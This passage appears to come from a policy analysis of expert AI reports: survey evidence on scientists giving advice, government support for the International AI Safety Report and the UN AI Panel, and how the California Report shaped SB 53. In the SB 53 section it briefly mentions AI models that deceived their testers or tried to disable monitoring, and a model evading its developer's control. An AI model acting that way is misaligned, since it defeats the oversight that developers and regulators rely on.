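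An adviser whom a governor has asked for ideas can still be useful if people think the adviser is honest but less objective. The International AI Safety Report has a greater need to be seen as objective, because governments that disagree about policy are all supposed to be able to use it.

Support is broad outside these two countries but less enthusiastic. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025), people rated their agreement with several statements about scientists' role in society and policymaking. The average rating was 3.64 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and about a quarter typically chose the middle of the scale, which suggests that around half were in favour. People who already trusted scientists were more supportive. The overall figures are therefore least informative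 about people with less trust in scientists, who would be the most likely to lose trust in a panel that advocated policies.

Thürmer and colleagues cite a survey in which 51% of Americans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates. The share was 67% among Democrats and 35% among Republicans. In 15 Danish focus groups, citizens, journalists and scientists largely favoured neutral communication.

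In German surveys reported in *An anchor in troubled times*, the share of respondents who said that political decisions should be based on science rose from 56% in September 2019 to 81% in April 2020. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first question was about climate change and the second about COVID. Over the same period, more Germans came to agree that it is not up to scientists to get involved in politics. Respondents apparently wanted politicians to follow the evidence and scientists to leave politics to the politicians, which is close to how the UN Panel sees its job.

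General questions like these leave each person to imagine the policy, and someone who says that scientists should advocate specific policies is probably thinking of policies they like. Kotcher's participants instead read about a specific case, a nuclear power plant, and Wilson's rating fell. When surveys and experiments disagree about how people react to advice, the experiments are the better guide because participants are reacting to specific advice.

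### Readers who work on policy

The main audience for both AI reports is officials and legislators, not the public. Because officials and legislators have to decide what to do next, they may not want the same things from experts as the public does.

In *Evidence briefs and deliberative dialogues* (2014), Moat, Lavis and colleagues studied policymakers and other participants in Burkina Faso, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Uganda and Zambia who read short briefs on a health problem and then met to discuss it. The briefs set out evidence but deliberately made no recommendations, much like the International AI Safety Report. Of the 530 participants, 304 answered questions about the briefs.

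They liked the briefs very much and rated every feature favourably. But they found it least helpful that the briefs did not end with recommendations and that nobody at the meetings tried to reach a consensus. This is the most direct evidence of the neutral format's drawbacks, and it comes from people who had used the format and approved of it overall.

The finding still needs some care because nobody read a version with recommendations. Participants were comparing the brief with one they imagined, and each may have imagined advice they agreed with. More than four in ten did not return the questionnaire. Readers can also find a brief less helpful without trusting it less. An official who wanted a recommendation might have dismissed the whole document if it had recommended something they disagreed with.

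Beynon, Chapoy and colleagues (2012), in *What Difference does a Policy Brief Make*, came closer to testing the effect of an opinion inside a document. They wrote a brief on research about agricultural programmes in poorer countries, randomly gave readers different versions, some with an opinion piece, and used a control group for comparison. According to the IDS Impact and Learning Team (2012), which took part in the study, the aims included finding out whether an opinion piece made the brief more or less influential and whether a famous author helped. Lawrence Haddad, the director of the Institute of Development Studies, lent his name to test the effect of a famous author.

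Which version of the brief people read made little difference to what they believed. The journal article *What is the impact of a policy brief* (Masset, Gaarder and colleagues, 2013) also reports that none of the briefs did much to change the minds of readers who already had a firm view, though they helped some readers without one to form an opinion. Adding an opinion made the evidence neither less nor more convincing to these readers.

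The sample is the main weakness. The World Bank's *Do policy briefs change beliefs* reports that the researchers emailed 75,000 people. Just over 800 of them, about 1%, took part (Research to Action, 2012). The participants were highly educated and already interested in the topic, and were probably more willing than most people to read policy briefs.

The result about prior opinions may be more relevant to AI than the one about the opinion piece. Many legislators probably have no settled view on, say, how to define a frontier model. If a report mainly influences people who have not made up their minds, publishing it early matters more than whether its tone is neutral or prescriptive.

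### From one scientist to a panel on AI

Nearly all the experiments on credibility used a single scientist, but groups write the AI reports. A group could lose less trust by recommending something, because a proposal that thirty people with different opinions have agreed on looks less like one person's politics. It could also lose more, because people can blame an individual who speaks out of turn, but a recommendation from the UN Panel would carry the UN's name. The only institutions in these studies were journals that endorsed Biden. In Zhang's experiment, *Nature* lost far more trust than scientists in general did, but there is no way to tell how much of the difference was due to its being an institution and how much to its endorsement.

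Climate change is also an imperfect stand-in for AI. Americans have argued about it along party lines for decades, which may explain why conservatives rated Wilson lower even before he had recommended anything. Where opinions on AI are less fixed, people could judge a neutral report more fairly than they judge a neutral climate scientist, and a bold recommendation could have more influence on which party adopts the issue. The experiments on single measures also suggest that how much trust an expert panel risks losing depends on what it recommends. Public incident reporting is probably closer to hand-washing signs, while a ban on training larger models may be closer to compulsory flu shots, because it could affect the price and quality of tools that many people use.

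The experimental results are hardest to extend from the public to governments. Volunteers in an experiment have nothing at stake and give a first impression within minutes, while governments have companies to protect, allies to consider and officials who will read the whole report. A government can also object to an inconvenient finding as easily as to a recommendation. The United States opposed the appointment of the UN Panel's members before the Panel had written anything, so its objection can't have been to the wording.

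## Who has accepted and who has rejected each report

Besides the experiments, the evidence includes public actions by governments, companies and campaign groups, such as nominating an adviser, voting on a panel's members or quoting a report to a legislator. These groups often act for reasons other than trust, so what they give up by acting matters as much as which side they take.

### What it means for 30 countries to back a report

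The UK government (2024) announced that over 30 nations supported the interim version of the International AI Safety Report, and later descriptions of the series have used similar phrases. The press release for the second edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), was worded more carefully, describing the report as backed by an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 "countries and international organisations". According to Bengio and colleagues, the 32 nominators were 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD.

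Nominating an adviser commits a government to very little, since the government has no part in approving the text. The rules for the first edition, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), allowed a nominee who still disagreed with the near-final draft to have the disagreement noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), has a short section for such views. Neither full edition has one, perhaps because later nominees had fewer objections or settled them with the writers.

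Governments also chose people with very different jobs. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists ministry officials from Kenya and Türkiye, university academics from Brazil and Chile, and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony for Japan. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of the funding agency Research Ireland, described his role as a conduit to the country's AI experts (Silicon Republic, *'The stakes are high'*, 2025), which means passing on comments rather than giving the government's consent.

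Panel members have one duty besides commenting. According to the UK government's July 2025 list of members, *International AI Safety Report*, they "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". A government that keeps a nominee therefore accepts that someone it chose will publicise the findings, but it does not vouch for them, as the report's disclaimer about government views makes explicit. "Backed" can mean at most that 29 governments thought the process worth joining and were content for their nominees to promote its results.

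### The American withdrawal

The United States is the only country that had a nominee for the first edition and none for the second.

| Date | Document | Countries on the panel | American nominee |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | 30 | Saif Khan, Commerce Department |
| January 2025 | First edition | 30 | Saif Khan, Commerce Department |
| July 2025 | List of panel members | 30 | Abby Warren, Commerce Department |
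| November 2025 | Second Key Update | 30 | Names no nominees |
| February 2026 | Second edition | 29 | None |

American participation continued at first under Donald Trump. Six months into his second term, the Commerce Department still had a nominee, though not the one who had served under Joe Biden. The November update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*) still counted 30 countries, so the withdrawal probably became final in the three months before the second edition came out.

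Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier versions of the 2026 edition and then declined to sign the final one. The published rules do not call for signatures, so in practice "declined to sign" means that the country's name no longer appeared on the list.

The administration's reasons are unknown, and the Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist's question about the decision. The administration may have disliked the content, since it had seen drafts. It may also have been withdrawing from international commitments in general, as it had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reported that a year earlier the administration had refused to join the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe. Vice President Vance warned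 at the time that regulation could "kill a transformative industry".

However, the administration does sign some international statements on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach. A blanket dislike of such texts is therefore a less convincing explanation. But the United States hosted the summit that produced the statement, and a host government has more control over a text than one of 30 governments on a panel run by someone else.

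Leaving out recommendations did not keep the United States' support. It may have helped to keep the support of the other 29, which include countries with very different AI policies, such as China, Saudi Arabia and France. Nobody can tell how many of them would have continued to support a report that advised them to regulate.

### The vote on the UN Panel

On 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote. The 117 states that voted in favor included America's allies in Europe and Asia, as well as Russia and China.

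The Assembly held a recorded vote only because the United States asked for one. Six months earlier, it had created the Panel by consensus. Uruguay, speaking for the large group of developing countries and China, said it regretted the vote, as did Mexico.

The American delegation objected mainly that the Panel and the Global Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Its representative wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" important technologies. Newsday (2026) reported that the delegation also said the UN had chosen the Panel's members in a "non-transparent way", and that the United States would not give up authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

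A neutral mandate answers only a small part of these objections. *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, from UNRIC, the UN's information office for Western Europe, confirms that it addresses any fear that the Panel would regulate AI. But a government that thinks the UN should have no role in AI will object to UN findings as well as UN advice. Leaving out recommendations also doesn't make the selection of members more transparent.

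The United States also left the International AI Safety Report, which complicates this explanation because that report has no UN mandate. The United States might not have supported the UN Panel's work at a different institution either.

Ukraine supported the Panel and joined a statement by the EU and other countries welcoming it, but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Newsday identified the expert as Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics.

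Policy neutrality could not have answered this objection, and may even make such objections more serious. When a panel issues recommendations, governments can see what a suspect member might have wanted and argue about it openly. On a panel that only assesses evidence, that member's influence would lie in which findings the others leave out or tone down, which outsiders would find much harder to spot. Requiring members to disclose their interests and step aside from particular topics would reassure Ukraine more than banning the panel from giving advice.

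The United Kingdom welcomed the Panel but made a similar request. Its representative urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and then publish those procedures.

While designing the Panel, governments disagreed about what its independence should mean. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the Panel and a larger one in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Letting governments help choose a panel's members may increase trust in it among governments with few AI researchers of their own and reduce trust among those with many.

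The American rejection was also partial. Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on the Panel in a personal capacity. When the Panel presented its first report in Geneva in July, the United States sent a White House adviser to the Global Dialogue. The adviser spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

### China's participation

China has taken part in both neutral projects. It nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences for the interim report and the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University have been senior advisers to every edition. China also has two experts on the UN Panel, Song Haitao and Wang Jian. When the Assembly appointed them, the Chinese representative asked the Panel to treat help for countries that lack AI capacity as a "core issue".

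Chinese companies have been less involved. Zhipu, which develops language models, reviewed the first edition, but none of the 18 companies that Bengio and colleagues thank for reviewing the second edition, from 2026, is Chinese. OpenAI reviewed only the second edition. Companies miss a review for many reasons, including a busy month, so neither change is strong evidence of how much a company trusts the report. Still, the second edition received comments from most of the leading American developers and none from their main competitors in China.

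China has taken part in these reports while also building its own institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. China loses nothing by supporting reports that make no recommendations, so its support is weak evidence that it would accept a finding that hurt its interests.

Adding members from more countries to a panel can win its reports the trust of some governments and lose that of others, even if the text stays the same. A developing country may see a panel with both American and Chinese members as fairer than one from a single bloc. The American delegation, however, gave the possible influence of authoritarian governments as a reason to vote no.

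### Researchers and critics

Many AI researchers doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe, and some of them have worked on the International AI Safety Report. Arvind Narayanan advised on the interim report and both full editions, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor joined the writing group for both full editions. Narayanan returned twice after seeing how the writers handled comments, which is better evidence of his confidence in the process than advising once would be.

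Other sceptics are missing from the contributor lists. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and has called the idea that AI threatens human existence "complete B.S.", is not listed in any edition. The lists do not show whether he was invited.

In the interim report, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Computer Weekly headlined its article *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*. Disclosing the disagreement gives readers less reason to think that one faction has captured the project, but it may make the report less useful to officials who want a clear answer.

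The UN Panel did the opposite and received sharper criticism. A week after its first report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had played down disagreement. They pointed out that the Panel's job includes documenting where experts differ, yet it presented a broad consensus and noted only that no member endorsed every point. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so the objection was not to having a panel at all.

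The same critics questioned the Panel's independence. The report listed its donors but not how much each gave or on what conditions, and it did not declare individual members' interests. The critics stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They also pointed out that the Panel warned against relying on developers to assess their own systems, but based much of its account of AI capabilities on tests and forecasts from developers and people close to them. That complaint is fair, although developers have most of the evidence and the Panel had only about four months.

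Their complaint about balance is harder to judge. Tucker and colleagues wrote that the Panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk, matching the research interests of some prominent members, and covered the inequalities and harms of existing systems much less thoroughly. But people wanted different things from the UN, which received over 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put help with building capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. The Panel could have moved closer to either view without making any recommendations, and someone would still have called the result unbalanced.

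Another article, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026), criticizes the UN, not the Panel's evidence.

The Panel also had a friendlier reception from several participants at a private meeting of officials and experts in late July, which Tanner and colleagues summarised without naming the speakers. These participants were optimistic about the Geneva talks and credited the Panel's report with widening the UN's discussion from capacity-building to safety and security. Some also saw agreement growing across international forums, partly because the two neutral reports cover many of the same risks. Some overlap was likely anyway, since Bengio helped to lead both.

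These critics asked how the Panel had chosen its topics, weighed its sources and dealt with dissent. None complained that it had failed to tell governments what to do. When a report makes no recommendations, critics have one less thing to argue about and look more closely at the rest.

### How both sides used the California Report

No government voted on the California Report or nominated anyone to advise on it. The clearest evidence of its reception is in letters about SB 53, the bill Scott Wiener introduced after the SB 1047 veto. Supporters and opponents of the bill both quoted the report's experts in these letters, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in *SB 53* (September 2025).

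Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote that the bill was in keeping with the direction set by Newsom and his working group. It said that the group had endorsed "trust but verify" and that SB 53 put this approach into practice through disclosure. That reading was generous, because the legislature had just removed independent audits, the bill's strongest means of verifying what companies said.

Three business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. They asked for the bill to be "better aligned with the final findings" of the working group and quoted its warning against thresholds based on company size. The bill placed its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The groups cited DeepSeek, as the working group had, to argue that a small company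 could build a dangerous model and escape those duties.

The bill's critics were right about what the working group had written on thresholds, but they stretched another passage. They claimed that the group had warned against the level of disclosure in the bill, and quoted its advice to be careful about revealing specific vulnerabilities. That advice was about information the public could read, while the duty they were criticising was to send confidential summaries to a state office.

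On whistleblowers, the three business groups didn't mention the experts. They argued that existing law already protected employees enough, while Bommasani and colleagues had been open to extending those protections. The groups cited the report as an authority only where it helped them. This is normal in lobbying, and Anthropic had also chosen a convenient phrase.

Both sides also had a reason to sound respectful, because Newsom had commissioned the report and would decide whether to sign the bill. A lobbyist who called the experts incompetent would have insulted the judgement of the person they most needed to persuade. Both sides' letters are therefore good evidence that the report was influential in Sacramento, but weaker evidence that either side trusted it.

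Campaign groups had been more openly critical at the draft stage, when some found the advice too timid. Many later supported SB 53, including the Future of Life Institute, Common Sense Media and several unions. Other groups, such as the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. However, an organisation could support the bill while finding the report weak, or oppose it while agreeing with the experts on most points.

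### Why the endorsements are hard to compare

The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel needed acceptance from sovereign states, which can easily leave. California's experts needed it from companies, campaign groups and politicians within one state, where leaving is much harder. A developer that dislikes the working group must still obey any law the legislature passes, so it has good reason to engage with the report and argue about what it means. The United States, by contrast, could ignore the second International AI Safety Report with no obvious loss.

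The same number of supporters can therefore mean different things. The list of 29 countries shows that a neutral report can bring together rival governments, though most of the 29 only nominated an adviser. The California letters show that companies and trade associations on opposite sides of a bill were willing to argue from the same text, but they were all subject to the same governor, and nobody asked China or France whether they accepted it.

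Better evidence would come from cases in which someone accepted part of a report that went against their own interests. Anthropic comes closest, since it supported legal duties for itself. But it told legislators that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed, so the duties would require less change from it than from a company without those practices.

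## From the California Report to SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, about three months after the California Report came out. That order of events alone doesn't show that the report influenced the law, but tests of credit, content and timing can help determine whether it did.

A law passes the credit test if the officials behind it say it draws on the report. It passes the content test if its text matches what the experts advised, preferably in details that legislators are unlikely to have found elsewhere. It passes the timing test if legislators added those provisions to the bill after the experts published their advice, and no other explanation fits better. A law should pass all three tests, because politicians may praise a report to please whoever commissioned it, and a law may resemble a report because both borrowed from an earlier bill.

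### Who credited the experts

In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Later in the analysis, it said more carefully that the bill incorporated "some of" them.

The Legislature also credited the experts in the law itself. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, opens with findings, one of which states that the working group "has recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". Several others repeat the report's key principles almost word for word. For example, Bommasani and colleagues had written that policymakers can "simultaneously protect consumers, leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices", and the law contains the same phrase.

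Bommasani and colleagues called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public-facing information key instruments for increasing transparency. The matching sentence in SB 53 leaves out third-party evaluations, which is also where the final law falls furthest short of their advice.

Newsom also credited the report. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the report". In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), Newsom wrote of shaping "well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". In June, Bommasani and colleagues had written that California could "provide a blueprint for well-balanced policies beyond its borders". Newsom's staff probably borrowed the phrase.

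SB 53 therefore passes the credit test easily, but nearly everyone who credited the report had a reason to do so. Newsom had commissioned the report, so praising it reflected well on him, and Wiener needed Newsom's signature. Encode AI (2025), a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, announced in July that new amendments would codify the experts' recommendations, which helped make the amendments sound moderate. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were more restrained than the politicians, saying in the governor's press release only that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

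Wiener introduced the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 7 January, ten weeks before the working group published a draft of its report. That version was a single sentence stating an intent to establish safeguards for frontier models that might include the group's findings. He had evidently decided to use the report whatever it recommended, which suggests that he valued its origin at least as much as its arguments.

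### How the law compares with the advice

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Most of these duties concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

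The table compares the enacted law with the report.

| Subject | What Bommasani and colleagues advised | What SB 53 requires | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Publish how developers assess risks, reduce them and secure their models | Large developers publish a framework, follow it and review it every year | Close |
| Transparency reports | Disclose information in five areas, including data acquisition and effects after release | All frontier developers publish basic facts about each new model, and large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Partial |
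| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report dangers that break no law | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks, but not contractors | Partial |
| Third-party evaluation | Protect independent researchers from bans and lawsuits | Large developers say how far they involved outside evaluators, but need not involve any | Weak |
| Incident reporting | Start with a narrow list, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | Developers report four kinds of incident within 15 days, and the public may report them too | Close |
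| Thresholds | Avoid generic measures of company size, and do not rely on computation alone | Combines computation with company revenue | Mixed |

The close matches between the California Report and SB 53 are weaker evidence of the report's influence than they look. SB 1047 already contained safety protocols, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. New York legislators were considering a similar bill while the report was still being written, as Bommasani and colleagues mention. Wiener could have come up with most of the left-hand column of the table without reading the report.

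Small details are better evidence of the report's influence. When the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, SB 53 requires it to consider how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how easily it can tell, and whether outsiders can check. The report compares thresholds by the same three criteria, in the same order, and the law uses its term "external verifiability". The committee's description of SB 1047 contains no such list, so the report is by far the most likely source.

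SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents, and SB 53 adds a way for members of the public to report them. The committee linked this addition directly to the experts' advice to combine mandatory and voluntary reporting.

A provision that matched the report even more closely was dropped before the bill passed. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers had received, whether the developer was paying them, and whether it had limited what they could disclose. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the July version of the bill would have required developers to publish nearly all of this. The final law requires them to disclose only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". Comparing the report with only the final law therefore understates how much Wiener took from the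 experts.

The law also addresses models that companies use internally, whether or not they later release them. Bommasani and colleagues had argued that oversight should cover such use because some models had deceived their testers or tried to disable monitoring. Large developers must now send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The July version of the bill would have made these assessments public, but under the law the summaries are confidential.

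### Where the law departs from the report

The law's disclosure rules cover safety practices, security and testing, but not how developers acquired their training data or how people use their models after release. California already had a separate law on training data, which may explain that omission. The omission of use after release is harder to explain, since Bommasani and colleagues had found that companies were least open about it.

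The law contains no safe harbor for independent researchers, although this was the experts' most concrete proposal on outside evaluation. In July, the Assembly committee had instead added annual independent audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, and described this as implementing the experts' recommendations. The audits were to start in 2030 so that enough auditors would exist by then. The Legislature removed them in September without adding a replacement.

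The experts warned that generic measures of company size can miss important developers, but a few pages earlier they had written that a threshold based on revenue or head count could be appropriate if the aim was to protect start-ups. The committee gave that reason when it added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July.

The increase to $500 million in September is harder to justify on the same grounds, because a company earning $400 million a year is not a struggling start-up. The law still requires such a company to publish basic information and report serious incidents if it trains a large enough model. But the clause on civil penalties mentions only large frontier developers. If the company failed to report that someone had stolen its model and killed people with it, the attorney general could not fine it under that clause. The experts had warned about a similar gap.

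SB 53 also makes the threshold harder to change than Bommasani and colleagues wanted. The July version of the bill would have let the attorney general redefine a "large developer" by regulation from 2027. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only make yearly recommendations, and the Legislature has to pass a new law to adopt them. The Office of Emergency Services also cannot add new kinds of incident to the list of those that must be reported, although Bommasani and colleagues had suggested that agencies might need such a power.

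Critics have exaggerated how much SB 53's whistleblower protections differ from the California Report's advice. The report weighed the benefits of covering contractors against the costs but did not recommend covering them, so the Legislature did not reject its advice when it left contractors out. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* claims that the experts recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

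The same article says that the law protects employees only if harm has already occurred or they predict a catastrophe. But the enacted text also protects employees who report that a developer has violated the law's own requirements, for instance by publishing a false statement about catastrophic risk.

But the article is right that the protection is narrow. It covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". SB 53 does not protect an engineer on another team who finds a dangerous fault that breaks no law, even if the fault could kill hundreds of people. The experts had suggested broader protection for cases like this.

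### How the bill changed during 2025

The timing test depends on what the bill contained before the experts published. The table gives its main stages.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Contents of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | Wiener introduces SB 53 | One sentence of intent |
| By 5 March | First detailed version | Whistleblower protection and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster |
| 18 March | Experts publish their draft | Unchanged in subject |
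| Late May | Senate passes the bill | Still whistleblowers and CalCompute |
| 17 June | Experts publish the final report | Still whistleblowers and CalCompute |
| 9 July | Wiener announces amendments | Adds safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting |
| 16 July | Assembly committee hearing | Committee proposes audits, a revenue threshold and 24-hour reports of imminent threats |
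| 5 September | Final amendments | Removes audits and contractors, and lowers the maximum penalty |
| 13 September | Final Senate vote | As amended |
| 29 September | Newsom signs | Becomes law |

The two subjects in the spring version did not come from the report. Both had been part of SB 1047, and both appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), which summarises a copy of the bill collected on 5 March, almost two weeks before the draft report came out. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) analysed in April already protected employees who disclosed a "critical risk", whether or not anyone had broken a law.

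For the duties to publish safety information and report incidents, however, the order of events is what one would expect if the report had influenced the bill. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), some supporters of AI safety had been disappointed that the early version contained no reporting or auditing requirements. Twenty-two days after the final report appeared, Wiener announced amendments that included reporting requirements.

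But Wiener may have had tactical reasons to wait. The experts' March draft had already recommended transparency and incident reporting, and he did not add them to the bill for nearly four months. By then the Senate had approved a much less controversial version. *California Senate advances bill protecting AI whistleblowers* (Miller, 2025) described that version as focused on whistleblowers and on computing resources for researchers and start-ups. The vote was 37 to 0. When the expanded bill returned in September, senators approved it by 29 votes to 8, according to *CA SB53* (LegiScan, 2025). If Wiener had always planned a larger bill, it would have made sense to take the easy vote first, and the final report would then have influenced the timing of his amendments more than his decision to make them.

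### The September amendments

The last round of changes mostly moved the bill away from the report. The Assembly committee said they were meant "to address opposition concerns". Besides dropping audits and contractors, the Legislature cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. It also shortened the list of reportable incidents. In July, the bill covered any theft of a model's weights, but the final law covers a theft only if it results in death or injury.

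One change instead broadened the definition of catastrophic risk. In the July version, a risk had to threaten more than 100 people to count, and the final version lowered that threshold to 50.

It is hard to tell who asked for which change. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters that organisations had sent to other committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI said that companies had worried about bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets if too many people could claim whistleblower protection.

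Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported in late August that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry while trying to persuade Newsom to sign it. Lobbying therefore explains the September cuts better than the California Report does.

Industry did not get everything it wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for more time to investigate incidents. The final law contains no correction period and keeps the 15-day deadline. The groups also complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error. They had quoted the experts against the revenue threshold too, without success, so citing the report did not guarantee a concession.

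Over 50 organisations supported the bill by the September hearing, including the University of California, several unions and many AI safety groups. Nine opposed it or asked for amendments, all of them business or trade associations. Some supporters later regretted the compromise. Oakland Privacy, which had backed an early draft partly because it protected whistleblowers broadly, told San Francisco Public Press that the final law was "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another on AI safety.

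### Rival explanations

Wiener was committed to regulating frontier AI long before the experts met. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* describes an earlier bill, SB 294, that would have made AI laboratories test advanced models and tell the state how they planned to respond to any risks they found. He followed it with SB 1047. He would very probably have introduced a bill in 2025 even without the report.

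His commitment does not explain why SB 53 became law, since the Legislature had also passed SB 1047 and Newsom had vetoed it. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, and a report Newsom had requested was a good place to look for one. MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* (2025) asked in the spring whether Newsom would sign such measures just because his working group approved of them.

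If this account is right, the report influenced the law largely through Newsom's authority. The same advice would probably have mattered much less if the professors had published it as an ordinary academic paper. The governor's staff may also have shaped the text directly, since Wiener thanked Newsom for "working with us to refine the legislation". Outsiders can't easily separate what the administration wanted from what its experts advised.

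Anthropic's support is a weaker explanation. The company gave Wiener's office "technical assistance" and was the only leading AI developer among the registered supporters. But it had also cautiously supported SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Anthropic's backing may have reassured some legislators, but it was not enough on its own to produce a law.

Practices across the AI industry did shape the law's content. Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", referring to promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models and establish safety protocols. Bommasani and colleagues had drawn on the same practices, so some of the resemblance between the report and the law comes from this shared source. The experts may have contributed mainly by arguing that the voluntary practices should be mandatory.

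The best alternative explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53 is that it requires much less than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, forbidden the release of dangerous models and created a new state board. SB 53 has none of these provisions, and its penalties are far smaller. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, fines under SB 1047 could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, regardless of the model's cost.

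The companies' reaction fits this explanation. Google, Meta and OpenAI all openly opposed SB 1047, but no AI developer appears under its own name on the September list of opponents to SB 53.

SB 53 does little to meet Newsom's main objection to the earlier bill, which concerned how it chose which models to regulate. SB 53 keeps the same threshold of 10^26 operations, takes no account of the setting in which people use a model, and reserves its heaviest duties for the richest companies. Since Newsom accepted this approach in 2025 after rejecting it in 2024, SB 53's lighter burden was probably a large part of why he signed it.

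But the experts were partly responsible for the lighter burden, because they had concentrated on disclosure and never proposed letting the state block a model's release. Wiener's July version, the closest to their advice, was already much milder than SB 1047. The September amendments made it milder still, for reasons that had little to do with the report.

SB 53 would almost certainly have been worded differently without the experts. Their influence shows in the findings, the criteria for revising definitions and the public's role in reporting incidents. The experts probably also helped bring the safety frameworks into the bill that summer, though Wiener already had precedents for those. It is much less certain whether California would have passed any law on frontier AI in 2025 without the report, because that depended on Newsom, and nobody outside his office knows what he would have signed.

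### New York's RAISE Act

MultiState (2025) tracked 1,102 AI-related bills in the 2025 state legislative sessions and counted only a dozen on AI safety, in nine states. Apart from SB 53, the most important was New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

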